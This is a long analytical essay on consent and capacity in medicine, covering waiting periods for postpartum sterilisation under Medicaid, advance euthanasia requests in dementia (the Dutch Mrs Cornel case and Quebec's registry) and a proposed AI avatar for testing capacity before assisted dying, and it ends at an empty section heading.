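About half of the women on Medicaid who ask for sterilisation after giving birth leave hospital without it. Arora, Chua and colleagues (2023), in *Medicaid and Fulfillment of Postpartum Permanent Contraception Requests*, studied 3,013 patients in four states whose records showed they wanted the operation. Among those on Medicaid, 52.8% had it before going home, compared with 70.8% of those with private insurance.

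The waiting period cannot explain all of this. Of the Medicaid patients who missed out on the operation, 42.2% had a valid consent form when they gave birth. West Virginia provided a rough test in July 2020, when it began using state money to pay for operations that did not meet the 30-day rule. *Medicaid policy change and the association between insurance and postpartum permanent contraception* (Dotson, Pleasants and colleagues, 2025) compared patients at one large hospital before and after the change. The share of Medicaid patients who got the operation was 55.0% in 2019 and 54.9% in 2021. The gap between Medicaid patients and other patients narrowed only because fewer of the others got it. The study included 423 patients, and the pandemic began between the two years, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But it gives no reason to expect that ending the wait alone would solve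 the problem.

Interviews with women in Texas reveal other obstacles. Potter, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Improving assessment of demand for postpartum tubal ligation among publicly insured women*, followed low-income women who gave birth at eight hospitals. Among those aged 21 or over who wanted no more children, 426 would have liked a sterilisation before going home, and 207 of them did not get one. Thirty-two had problems with the consent form, 37 could not afford the operation, and for others no operating room was free. Doctors told 14 that they were too young and 11 that they did not have enough children, even though every woman in the analysis was old enough under the federal rule. Most of the 207 mentioned wanting the operation only when an interviewer asked directly, so hospital records would have missed them.

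Greenberg, Thorne and colleagues (2023) found that many doctors in Canada, the United States and Britain are also reluctant to sterilise young women without children, although under professional guidelines age and number of children should not be obstacles.

Some women use the extra time to reconsider. Three months after the birth, 28 of the 184 Texan women researchers could still reach either wanted more children or no longer wished they had had the operation. The other 156 still wanted it or had since had it. Of the 54 women who had named sterilisation as their preferred method without prompting, only three had changed their minds. *Accessibility to postpartum tubal ligation after a vaginal delivery* looked at a hospital system where the operation did not depend on Medicaid payment. Most women there had the operation, and 98% of those who did not had asked to postpone it or go without.

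Women who do not change their minds can lose access to sterilisation because of the delay. Almost all the Texan women had public insurance when they gave birth, but most had no insurance six months later. Potter and colleagues estimate that, within 18 months, 12.5% of the women who missed out on sterilisation had conceived a pregnancy they were likely to carry to term. A woman who has to wait can ask for sterilisation again, but she cannot undo an unwanted birth. The waiting period therefore protects against a sterilisation she might regret, but not against an unwanted birth, which is also irreversible.

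### Proposals to change the rule

In 2023 the Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access asked the government to cut the wait to 72 hours, lower the minimum age to 18 and let the consent form stay valid for a year (*Updated recommendations for updating the federal sterilization consent policy and process*). It argued that the current rule burdens poor patients but not privately insured women, and that a wait cannot guarantee informed consent. Some people it consulted feared that changing the form without improving care more broadly could increase coercion.

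People the rule might affect also want it changed. For *Goals and Priorities of Community Members Regarding the Federally Mandated Medicaid Sterilization Policy*, Arora, Larkin and colleagues (2025) brought together 85 low-income residents of Michigan, who learned about the policy, questioned experts and discussed the options. They favoured a shorter wait or none, and wanted any new rule to apply to everyone, however they paid. A universal rule would at least end the odd arrangement in which richer women are trusted to decide more quickly. It would also give those women and their doctors a reason to object if the wait were too long.

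ACOG calls the Medicaid policy a barrier to fair access but admits it is unclear how to write a rule that prevents coercion without obstructing women who want the operation. The California abuses happened in the same years that others were calling for looser restrictions. As of June 2026, the 30-day wait and the minimum age of 21 were still in force.

### Regret does not make consent invalid

Suppose Carla understands the operation, waits her thirty days and goes ahead. At 33 she divorces, and two years later she wants a child with her new husband. As with Martin's kidney, regretting the operation does not make her earlier consent invalid. ACOG uses the phrase "dignity of risk" for the idea that the freedom to make one's own decisions includes the freedom to make some that one later regrets.

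Suppose another patient, Denise, signs because a doctor hints that she will otherwise lose her benefits. She never wants another child and never thinks about the operation again. Her consent was still invalid. Anyone who agrees with Chwang that not minding afterwards can have the same effect as consent would have to say that the doctor did not wrong her. That is hard to accept, because the doctor could then make the same threat to a hundred women and wrong only those who turned out to mind.

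Poor information may be a more common problem than threats. *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women* cites a study in which nearly half of sterilised women wrongly believed that surgery could easily restore their fertility. Over a third thought the tubes would grow back together or unblock themselves within a few years. The official form does not reliably correct such beliefs. Chiang and colleagues cite another study in which 34% of people who had read the form still thought the operation was reversible, and they note that critics find its language too difficult. If false beliefs are this widespread, a survey of regret probably misses many women who misunderstood what they agreed to but have never regretted it.

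Regret can still be a sign that something went wrong. ACOG points out that a woman may ask for a reversal because somebody misled or coerced her, or because she could not get a reversible method. Chiang and colleagues found that, in the 2006–2019 surveys, Black women's odds of wanting a reversal were 1.7 times those of white women, after adjusting for income, age and other differences. Given the history, this is a good reason to investigate how doctors counsel Black patients, although it does not prove that any particular woman's consent was invalid. Unlike sterilisation, which does not alter a woman's judgement, brain stimulation might itself cause the patient to approve of it later.

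### What regret rates are good for

The clearest use of these regret figures is disclosure. A doctor could tell Carla that about one in five women sterilised at 30 or younger in CREST later expressed regret, that newer surveys found rates of about one in eight or higher among women sterilised in their twenties, and that regret often follows a change of partner. She can then compare this with what she knows about her own life.

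Using the same figures to refuse her is much harder to justify. If doctors had turned away every woman aged 30 or younger in CREST, they would have refused about four women who never reported regret for each one who did. ACOG rejects age limits partly for this reason, and advises doctors in doubt to respect the patient's decision. It also opposes routine psychiatric visits to check that a patient is sure, because they add another barrier.

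Regret rates can also help to set the length of a waiting period, but the timing of regret is what matters, because a wait protects only people who reconsider before it ends. In the early CREST analysis, only 2.0% of the women regretted the operation after a full year, so a thirty-day wait could have spared very few of them regret. A wait long enough to catch most later regret would last for much of a woman's fertile life.

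A short wait is easier to defend because it keeps women from deciding under pressure. ACOG advises doctors generally not to sterilise a woman who first asks for it during labour, and to offer her another method of contraception and discuss sterilisation again later. Seventy-two hours would be enough to separate the decision from labour. The government would need to know how many women change their minds between the third day and the thirtieth to justify the other 27 days, and none of these studies counted them.

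## Advance requests for euthanasia by people who develop dementia

A person who asks in advance for euthanasia makes the request while she can still decide, usually after a diagnosis of dementia, and it takes effect once she no longer understands it. If a doctor then ends her life, nobody can learn whether she would have stood by her choice, whereas researchers can measure regret after sterilisation by asking the women years later.

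The Netherlands has allowed advance requests for euthanasia since 2002. The court case that tested them involved a 74-year-old woman with severe Alzheimer's disease, called Mrs Cornel in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022).

### Mrs Cornel's request

Mrs Cornel's mother had dementia and spent her last twelve years in a nursing home. Two of her brothers also died of Alzheimer's. When Mrs Cornel received the same diagnosis in 2012, she signed a request for euthanasia on a standard form and added a passage of her own. She wanted to die when she was "still passably conscious and no longer able to remain at home with my husband", and she definitely did not want to live in an institution for people with dementia. Her family doctor and her geriatrician both thought she was competent to decide this. By signing the form, she also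 accepted the risk that a doctor would act on the request when she might have changed her mind if she could think clearly.

In January 2015 she updated the passage. She still rejected the nursing home, but she now asked for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". She probably made the change because the geriatrician had told her that the Royal Dutch Medical Association then expected patients to confirm their wish shortly before euthanasia. The new wording left it unclear whether she wanted to die once she had to enter a nursing home, or only at a moment she herself chose before then.

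A year later her family doctor judged that she could no longer decide about euthanasia, and in March 2016 she entered a nursing home against her will. She had worked with young children all her life, and she handed out tasks to the other residents as if they were her pupils. When they ignored her she became upset, and she hit and bit the staff who stepped in. At night she banged on doors, looking for her husband. She was calm most mornings, but the rest of the time she was mostly anxious, angry or in despair. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Marinou Arends, the home's geriatrician, asked her three times whether she should help her to die, Mrs Cornel never said yes, and she said that this would be going too far.

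After a month Arends began the euthanasia process. She consulted the family, the treatment team and two independent doctors, and everyone agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her request now applied. On the day, Arends did not tell her what was about to happen, and sedated her without her knowledge so that she would not panic or resist. Mrs Cornel half rose during the procedure, and her son-in-law laid her back. Arends reported this as physical resistance but later said it could equally have been a shock reaction, and an anaesthetist said it was a reflex.

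### From the review committee to the Supreme Court

Dutch doctors must report every case of euthanasia to a regional review committee, which checks it against the legal requirements. In 2018 the committees approved 6,120 of 6,126 cases (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019, *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*). The committee that reviewed Arends's case did not approve it, because it thought the request was ambiguous and that Arends should have erred on the side of caution. It also thought any sign of resistance should have made her reconsider, even from a patient who could not understand the procedure.

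A medical disciplinary court agreed about the wording, holding that euthanasia is too grave an act to leave room for interpretation. It also said that Arends should at least have tried to talk to Mrs Cornel, but gave Arends only a warning because she had investigated thoroughly and been open about what she did.

The criminal court acquitted Arends in September 2019. It read the request alongside what Mrs Cornel had told her doctors, husband and daughter over several years, and found it clear that she wanted euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home. The prosecutor had argued that Arends should have asked Mrs Cornel for confirmation. The court replied that a patient who understood neither her illness nor death could not confirm anything, and that the law did not require her to. This is the more sensible reading of the 2015 version, since an advance request would be useless if it worked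 only while its author could still ask in person. But the conversations show what she feared more clearly than they show when she wanted to die.

The case then went to the Supreme Court to clarify the law, with no risk to Arends's acquittal. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the judgment that April and explained when a doctor may follow such a request. The person must have specifically requested euthanasia for a time when advanced dementia had left her unable to express her will. Doctors may use other evidence of what she meant to interpret her words. She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, which is possible even if dementia is her only illness. Two independent doctors should assess the case instead of the usual one. The Court also overturned Arends's disciplinary sanction, as Dutch News reported in *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering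 severe dementia patient* (2020).

What the patient now says or does can still rule out euthanasia, but only if it shows that her condition is not the one she had in mind when she wrote the request. If she had written that she dreaded a life of fear and confusion, but now spends her days contentedly in the garden, her contentment would be evidence that the request does not apply. The Court did not say that a patient who resists can always stop the procedure, and it accepted that a doctor may have reason to sedate her beforehand in case she behaves unpredictably.

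### Dworkin and Dresser

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for following such requests. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he pointed out that one can consider a person with dementia as she is now, or in light of her whole life, of which dementia is the last stage. What is best for her today may not make that life better overall.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin based this on two kinds of interest. People have experiential interests in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain. They also have critical interests in living a life that is good by their own standards. A man who gives up his evenings for years to look after his father loses much pleasure, but he may think his life would have been worse otherwise. Dworkin holds that critical interests should take priority when the two conflict. Someone with severe dementia can no longer form or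 revise her critical interests, so the ones she had when competent still apply.

This is the basis of Dworkin's version of precedent autonomy. He argues that others must respect a competent person's decisions about his future care "even if they contradict the desires he has at a later point", in a sentence that Newton quotes when discussing life-sustaining treatment.

Dworkin's test case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's whom a medical student described as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known". Suppose that Margo, while competent, had asked to die once she reached this stage. Dworkin strongly suggests that her doctor should follow the request. This would respect her autonomy, and in his view it would also be best for her, because it would spare her a last stage of life that she had thought would spoil her life.

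The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. One of her reasons is that healthy people are bad at predicting what dementia will be like for them. Another is that the patient as she is now has her own interests, and following the directive could harm her. In later slides, *Advance Care Planning*, Dresser raises the possibility that such directives discriminate against the later self.

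Wijsbek and Nys have a good answer to the first of these objections, at least for Mrs Cornel. She had watched her mother's illness for years, and her prediction about herself was right. They also point out that some people object to losing their memory and understanding, even if they would be content. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who says that the prospect of happily watching the *Teletubbies* would not make dementia any less horrifying to him, so more information about contented patients would not change his mind.

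But it does not follow that a doctor should kill a contented patient who once held den Hartogh's view, and Dresser's second objection is stronger here. Wijsbek and Nys themselves distinguish a refusal of treatment from a request for euthanasia. A doctor violates Margo's autonomy by treating her against her earlier refusal, but not by declining to kill her, because no patient has a right to be killed by a doctor. A request for euthanasia at most gives a doctor permission, so Dworkin's argument from autonomy gives a doctor much less reason to end Margo's life than to withhold a treatment she had refused.

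In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that people with dementia can still have critical interests of their own, rejecting an assumption that Dworkin's argument needs. If she is right, some patients' present wishes reflect what they value, not just which experiences they enjoy. A woman who cannot remember last week may still care about being kind to the man in the next room. Dworkin could not then assume that the values she held before her dementia were her only ones.

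### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example that doesn't involve illness. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade with age. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as somebody else, and in middle age he does ask her to consent.

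Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe that she must keep her promise to the young man and that the older one cannot release her from it. Many people would be inclined to agree. Yet the older man is neither ill nor confused. He has had twenty more years to think about politics and has concluded that he was wrong. The young man's sincerity doesn't explain why his ideals should govern someone who has considered and rejected them. Anyone who wants to enforce an earlier wish needs a further reason to prefer it to the later one.

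In psychiatric directives, which a patient can revise once she recovers, that reason is that she has temporarily lost the ability to decide. Den Hartogh offers a similar reason for dementia, which is that a patient's old values have only "disappeared beyond the horizon". She has not given them up for new ones, unlike the nobleman, or Saul when he became the apostle Paul. This fits Mrs Cornel well, since she had written that she wanted to stay with her husband and still searched the corridors for him at night. It fits less well if a patient has come to care about new things, as Jaworska thinks some do.

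Some critics take the nobleman's instruction to his wife literally and argue that severe dementia leaves a different person. On Parfit's account, someone survives as the same person only if enough psychological connections, such as memories, link her earlier and later selves. Mrs Cornel did not recognise herself in the mirror. If she had become someone else, her request would be one person's permission to kill someone else. Wijsbek and Nys reply that she was still the same human being, even if her personality had gone, and the one she had worried about when she made the request. Asscher and van de Vathorst add that if the law treated her as a new person, no advance directive could be valid, including a refusal of resuscitation, which few of these critics would want to lose. The dispute over authority remains even if she is the same person throughout, as it does for the nobleman.

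### How often doctors follow these requests

Few Dutch doctors have done what Arends did. Medical Xpress (2020) reported fewer than 20 cases of euthanasia in advanced dementia between 2002 and her trial in 2019. In 2017 Dutch doctors reported 169 cases involving dementia, three of them at an advanced stage, according to *Bioethical implications of end-of-life decision-making in patients with dementia*. The others were at an early stage, when patients can often still request euthanasia themselves. These figures do not show what share of requests doctors follow, because the committees see only the cases in which euthanasia took place.

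Doctors' attitudes suggest that the share is low. A Dutch interview study, *Opinions about euthanasia and advanced dementia*, reports that patients and the public are more willing than doctors to accept euthanasia at this stage. Before the trial, 220 doctors declared in a newspaper advertisement that they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it. Asscher and van de Vathorst report that the prosecution made doctors more cautious even about uncontroversial cases. A specialist euthanasia centre began receiving more referrals, including patients with terminal cancer whose own doctors might previously have helped them.

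Someone who cannot rely on her doctor to act later may decide to die sooner. The Canadian Department of Justice describes the case of Audrey Parker, who had terminal cancer and approval for an assisted death. She feared losing capacity before the date she wanted, so she chose an earlier one. Requiring everyone to confirm the request just before they die protects people who would have changed their minds, but it can lead others to die sooner than they wanted. The waiting period for sterilisation involves a similar trade-off.

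### Quebec's system

Quebec has accepted advance requests since 30 October 2024. Only a person diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that leads to incapacity can make one, according to the *Rapport annuel d'activités* (2025) of the Commission sur les soins de fin de vie, which oversees end-of-life care in the province. A doctor or specialised nurse practitioner helps the person make the request, which goes into a government registry.

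The patient describes the symptoms and suffering that should lead to an assisted death. Sandra Demontigny, who has early-onset Alzheimer's, told Lethbridge News Now that her conditions include whether she can remember her children. The patient can also name a trusted third person, who tells the medical staff about the request once the patient loses capacity and alerts them when the symptoms seem to have appeared. Even if that person does not, staff are legally required to check the registry when they learn that a patient with such an illness has lost capacity. Magennis and Carlson (2026) explain in *Breaking down Bill C-41* that staff must also respect any refusal or resistance at the time of the procedure, although they may judge that a movement was only a reaction to being touched.

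The registry held 1,110 requests on 3 July 2025, according to Quebec's health ministry in *Demande d'accès aux documents* (2025). The latest figure from the Gouvernement du Québec is 1,752 on 31 October, an increase of more than half in four months. These figures count requests received and don't show how many people have died as a result of one.

Quebec allows advance requests for euthanasia, but Canada's federal criminal law still prohibits them. Quebec's prosecution service has issued instructions meant to reassure doctors, but some remain unwilling to act for fear of prosecution, according to the right-to-die association AQDMD in *Annonce d'Ottawa sur l'aide médicale à mourir* (2026). In October 2026 the federal government introduced a bill to remove the conflict, and in November MPs sent it to committee, as Murray (2026) reported in *MPs send assisted dying bill to committee after Commons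 vote*. Each province would still need its own legislation, and Alberta has already decided not to allow advance requests.

*Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (Department of Justice Canada, 2026) explains that, under the bill, the patient would have to be suffering intolerably when she died, even if every condition in her request had been met. But the bill does not include the trusted third person or the duty to check the registry. Magennis and Carlson fear that staff will overlook some requests. They also note that relatives can feel that telling a doctor about the request amounts to authorising the death, so they value having someone who has knowingly agreed to tell the doctor.

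### Safeguards when nobody can confirm

Jessica had experienced mania before she wrote her psychiatric directive, and after her relapse she could say that the staff had been right to follow it. Mrs Cornel had seen severe dementia in her family but had never experienced it. She could not recover and say whether Arends had made a mistake, so all the checking had to happen beforehand.

Some of the review can happen while the person still has capacity. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Survey shows support for MAID advance consent, but ethical concerns persist* reports that Canadians in the federal consultation asked for regular chances to review, change or cancel a request. Mrs Cornel went over hers with her family doctor at check-ups every three months, which is strong evidence that she meant it. But she added the ambiguous phrase while revising the request, so whoever helps with a renewal should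 also check that the new version still works. An expiry date would be riskier than a reminder, because a patient who declined faster than expected could lose capacity before she renewed her request, and it would then expire.

Precise triggers help too, although dementia does not always produce clear ones. Suppose Mrs Cornel had asked to die when she no longer recognised her husband. She did recognise him when he visited, but she also mistook other visitors and residents for him. Admission to a nursing home is much easier to establish, but a person might settle in happily there. The Dutch and Canadian rules deal with that possibility by requiring suffering, so a doctor may not end the life of someone like Margo, whatever she wrote. Asscher and van de Vathorst think this is a mistake and would follow the directive even if the patient did not seem to suffer. They take Dworkin's argument seriously,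 but their position relies entirely on a decision that the patient can no longer review. If the doctor also has to find suffering, the earlier request and the patient's present interests must both support her death. A relative's or a computer's forecast of what she would have said could not replace either.

The hardest question is how much Mrs Cornel's resistance should count. For Martin, the point of no return came when the surgeon removed his kidney. If nothing Mrs Cornel did after losing capacity could have stopped her death, she passed that point when she lost capacity, months before she died and on a day that nobody could have identified at the time. If her refusal still counted, she kept some power to prevent her death until the end. Dougherty's account of consent would probably not protect a refusal made in her state of mind, but Sun's probably would.

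Wijsbek and Nys argue that it made no sense to ask her, since she did not know what euthanasia was. By the same reasoning, her saying twenty times a day that she wanted to die was not a request for it either. There is still a case for treating the two answers differently, because Arends could have reconsidered a wrong decision to stop the following week but could never have corrected a wrongful death. Stopping would also have done harm, since a woman in constant distress would have had to live longer in the condition she had tried to avoid. That is a reason to distinguish a settled refusal from a flinch at a needle, as Quebec does. Preferably, someone other than the doctor performing euthanasia would make that judgement, and they would have to make it before anyone sedates the patient, since she cannot resist once she is unconscious.

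## A proposed AI test of mental capacity before assisted dying

Mrs Cornel could no longer confirm her advance request for euthanasia, but most laws on assisted dying are for people who can still say what they want. Even then, someone has to certify that they have the capacity to decide. In January 2026 Philip Nitschke, an Australian doctor who founded the right-to-die group Exit International, again proposed using an AI to do this.

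### The avatar and its forerunner

Farrant's *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* describes a test in which an avatar would talk with the applicant and decide whether she has capacity. If she passed, she would have 24 hours to go ahead, after which she would have to take the test again. Early versions of the software exist, but nobody has independently validated them, and Nitschke hopes to run them alongside psychiatric assessments at first. According to van Kolfschooten's *The 'Sarco Suicide Pod' and Beyond*, the device he wants to combine with the test contained no AI when it was first used, in Switzerland in 2024. Swiss authorities later said that the device was incompatible with Swiss law.

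The forerunner dates from 1996, when assisted dying was briefly legal in Australia's Northern Territory. A dying patient of Nitschke's answered a fixed set of questions on a laptop before his assisted death. That program could check that he still said yes, but the law left doctors to judge his capacity, which the avatar would do itself.

Nitschke argues that any adult with capacity has a right to end her own life and should not need a doctor's permission. This is a poor argument for the software, because she would still need permission if she had to pass its test. He also argues that psychiatrists are inconsistent and bring their own preconceptions. He says he has seen many cases where "the same patient, seeing three different psychiatrists, gets four different answers".

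In many places, the person who certifies capacity is not a psychiatrist. Canada requires two independent assessments, which doctors or nurse practitioners can carry out, as *Descriptions and Experiences with Medical Assistance in Dying Models Across Canada* explains. In Oregon, doctors referred three patients, fewer than 1%, for a psychiatric consultation in 2022, according to the review *Assisted death in eating disorders*. The Complex Life & Death Decisions Research Group's *Capacity and assisted dying/assisted suicide* (2023), a submission to a British parliamentary committee, questions whether the assessor must always be a doctor. The English court that oversees mental capacity law already draws on psychologists and social workers. An avatar's lack of a medical degree therefore does not by itself rule it out as an assessor.

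A compulsory test would reverse the presumption of capacity, but many people want that for assisted dying, whether a person or an AI does the testing. Price, McCormack and colleagues (2014), in *Concepts of mental capacity for patients requesting assisted suicide*, analysed what experts told an English commission. Several wanted every applicant formally assessed, but the experts were inconsistent about whether the assessment should establish that she had capacity or that she lacked it. If the avatar's test is inconclusive, the applicant fails if it has to show capacity but passes if it has to show a lack of capacity.

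### How often clinicians disagree

In two studies, assessors agreed much more often than Nitschke's joke suggests. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues (2007), in *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments*, asked experts to read transcripts of interviews with 40 medical inpatients and found a mean kappa of 0.76. Two interviewers at a London psychiatric hospital, who saw the same 55 patients up to a week apart, agreed on 91% of them, a kappa of 0.82.

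Agreement was worse when five experienced psychiatrists judged from videotaped interviews whether people with Alzheimer's disease could consent to a drug trial or a trial of brain surgery, or could appoint someone else to decide about research. Kappa for pairs of psychiatrists ranged from 0.17 to 0.64, partly because some were stricter than others. The disagreements are probably concentrated among borderline patients. In Raymont and colleagues' study, the people the panel disagreed about scored between those everyone thought had capacity and those everyone thought lacked it.

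Everyday practice may well be worse than these studies suggest. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* found that clinicians recorded the proper legal criteria in fewer than 15% of assessments. Some evidence also supports Nitschke's complaint about preconceptions. In *Assisted dying and countertransference*, Gibbons and O'Reilly (2026) cite a Dutch survey in which doctors said that, in a quarter of requests for assisted dying, their decisions were directly influenced by the feelings they and the patient stirred in each other. As psychoanalysts, Gibbons and O'Reilly would be expected to take an interest in such feelings, but the finding comes from the doctors' own reports.

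None of these agreement studies was about a decision to die, and the standard tests aren't easily adapted to one. In *Assessment of decisional capacity*, Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025) found 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment, but none that assessors could use for assisted suicide without limitations or changes. The instruments are generally designed for people who are ill and choosing between treatments. The psychiatrist Gareth Owen thinks the right question is whether someone has the capacity to end her own life, but he says in *Capacity to end one's own life?* (2024) that experts are only "at the foothills" of knowing how to define that capacity and assess it reliably.

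Nitschke is therefore right that the result can depend on who does the assessing, at least in difficult cases. But there may be simpler remedies than replacing the assessors. In the London study, a panel that read only the interview transcripts agreed with the interviewer at a mean kappa of 0.60. With a second set of transcripts, the panel also received a summary of about 200 words on each patient's history and risks, and mean kappa rose to 0.84. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the background information probably helped. An avatar that knew only what the applicant told it would be like the panel without the summaries.

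### Language models as assessors

For comparison, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, gave three language models written summaries of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred to a hospital. A board of three specialists had assessed each person and recommended one of five outcomes, from no guardianship to full guardianship. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the board in 86.3% of cases. Kappa for the three models ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, which is within the range that human assessors achieve. The 86.3% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always recommended full guardianship would have matched the board in 65.8% of cases.

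For 27 people, the board had recommended a form of guardianship that people with an illness or disability can request for themselves. The models got only about 30% of these cases right and usually recommended full guardianship instead. The summaries did not say whether the person had asked for guardianship, which matters legally, and this partly explains the errors. Aydogan and colleagues also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had.

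The models were from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Still, their task was much easier than the avatar's would be. Specialists had already examined each person and recorded their findings, whereas the avatar would have to conduct the interview, notice when an answer did not make sense, and decide what to ask next. It would also have to judge someone's capacity to make one particular decision, while guardianship concerns their ability to manage their affairs in general.

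Nitschke suggests that an AI could be more neutral than a psychiatrist, although he accepts that AI assessments have shown bias. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) compared models with experts on how much support people with neurodevelopmental disorders should receive. The models reproduced human bias and inconsistency. They also rated their own intellectual humility higher than the experts rated theirs, but the models' ratings were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. An avatar that readily admits it might be wrong may therefore not be any more reliable.

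Nitschke wants the avatar because he thinks psychiatrists disagree about who has capacity. If they do, the avatar would be difficult to validate, because there is no agreed set of right answers to check it against. Kupsch and colleagues report that developers of existing instruments often compared their instruments with expert judgement, or with a general test of cognition that is unsuitable for assessing capacity. Running the avatar alongside psychiatrists would show how often it agreed with them, but not who was right when they differed. If the avatar wrongly passed someone who then died, no one could follow up with that person.

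### Errors and repeated attempts

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 applicants lack capacity and the test catches 95% of them, so five pass. If anyone who fails may try again, up to three attempts in all, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that a person without capacity fails all three times is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. About 14 of the 100 would then pass, instead of five.

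Retakes also help people who should pass. If the test wrongly fails 10% of the 900 applicants who have capacity, 90 of them would be refused if allowed one attempt, but only about one if allowed three. If everyone had to pass twice, on average fewer than one of the 100 people without capacity would get through, but 171 people who were entitled to decide would be refused. The rule about retakes can therefore matter as much as the test's accuracy.

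A person's results on repeated attempts would not be independent. When Aydogan and colleagues gave the models the same summaries a month later, each model repeated between 94% and 97% of its answers. If the avatar were equally stable, someone it had correctly failed would usually fail again, so three attempts might let through fewer than 14 people. But a second check by the same software would add almost nothing, because it would tend to repeat the first check's mistakes. In some parts of Canada, the second assessor does not know what the first one decided, which makes the second opinion more useful.

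Unlike a written summary, an applicant can work out which of her answers caused her to fail and prepare better ones, so her chance of passing could rise with each attempt. A doctor who knew about the earlier failures would ask what had changed.

Banning retakes would be unfair, because capacity can vary from day to day. In England and Wales, nobody may conclude that a person lacks capacity without first taking all practicable steps to help her decide. *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) notes that the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, the proposed assisted dying law for England and Wales, includes the same duty. Under that law, an avatar would have to explain things again in plainer words, or repeat the test on a better day, without coaching the applicant on how to pass.

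Varying capacity is also a reason for a pass to expire. But unlike a waiting period, such as the one for sterilisation, Nitschke's 24-hour window lets the applicant act immediately and makes her qualify again if she hesitates for a day. Someone who was unsure might feel that she had to use her pass before it expired.

Malhi and Hofstede (2026), in *Comorbid depression can compromise capacity*, recommend nearly the reverse. They want experienced clinicians to assess the applicant several times, talk to her family and her other doctors where possible, and find out how long she has held her view. *Forensic-psychiatric and medico-legal challenges in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, a review of the research on patients with mental disorders, also concludes that decisions tend to be more reliable when assessments are spread over time and involve several professions. Software could help with this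 by talking to the applicant every week and reporting changes to her assessors. To do this, it should keep a failed conversation on record even if she passes the next one.

### Opacity and accountability

Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, told Euronews in 2021 that such a system would be a "black box" and might entrench existing biases. An applicant who fails needs to know why so that she can challenge the result or get help with what she misunderstood, and anyone investigating a death needs to know why the applicant passed. *Testamentary capacity assessment in dementia using artificial intelligence* (Economou and Kontos, 2023) looks to explainable AI for a related task, judging whether people with dementia can make a valid will. Language models can produce explanations, and in the Turkish study specialists rated 84% of those they checked as adequate, but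 a plausible explanation may not describe what produced the result.

Van Kolfschooten asks who would be responsible if the system made a mistake. In ordinary euthanasia a doctor is accountable, but with an AI the responsibility could lie somewhere between the manufacturer, the healthcare provider and even the patient. The EU's AI Act treats medical AI as high-risk, but van Kolfschooten notes that it does not address systems designed for assisted dying. The Dutch courts could hold Arends to account for Mrs Cornel's death. With the AI test, a court could read the avatar's transcript but would still need to determine which person was responsible for the decision.

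These objections are strongest if the avatar can issue a pass by itself, and much weaker if it can only ask a human assessor to look again, because the assessor still has to examine the applicant, give reasons and sign the certificate. But false alarms would cause delays, which are serious for someone with only weeks to live.

### What a perfect test would miss

Suppose somebody builds a capacity test that never makes a mistake. Elaine, who has terminal cancer, takes it and passes. She understands her illness, can weigh her options, and says clearly that she wants to die.

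A patient might ask for assisted dying after her son has told her for months that he can't afford to look after her. She may understand her decision and still be giving in to him. She also believes that nobody can control her pain, because no one has told her what the local hospice offers. She has capacity, but she lacks information that valid consent also requires. The Complex Life & Death Decisions Research Group says that every legal framework it knows of treats capacity as necessary but not sufficient. It also points to the Canadian academic Jonas-Sébastien Beaudry's concern about people who see their choice as one between assisted dying and inadequate care. These people could pass any capacity test, but the test wouldn't show whether better care would have changed their minds.

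Elaine may also be depressed. According to Malhi and Hofstede, about one in four cancer patients has depression, and depression compromises capacity in nearly a third of the people who have it. A perfect test would fail the depressed people whose capacity is compromised and pass the rest, some of whom might feel quite different a month later. Drawing on three decades as a psychiatrist, including years in a hospice, Wilson Jones (2026) writes in *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death* that hopelessness and the feeling of being a burden can change, sometimes dramatically, even when the illness does not.

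Elaine's consent can be valid even if her wish to die would have passed, just as consent to sterilisation can be valid even if the person later regrets it. But the possibility that her wish would pass is a good reason to require more than consent on a single day. Besides capacity, the bill for England and Wales requires a "clear, settled and informed wish" and the absence of coercion or pressure. To check these, someone has to see Elaine more than once, tell her about the hospice, and find out what her son has been saying to her.

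## AI predictions of what an incapacitated patient would choose

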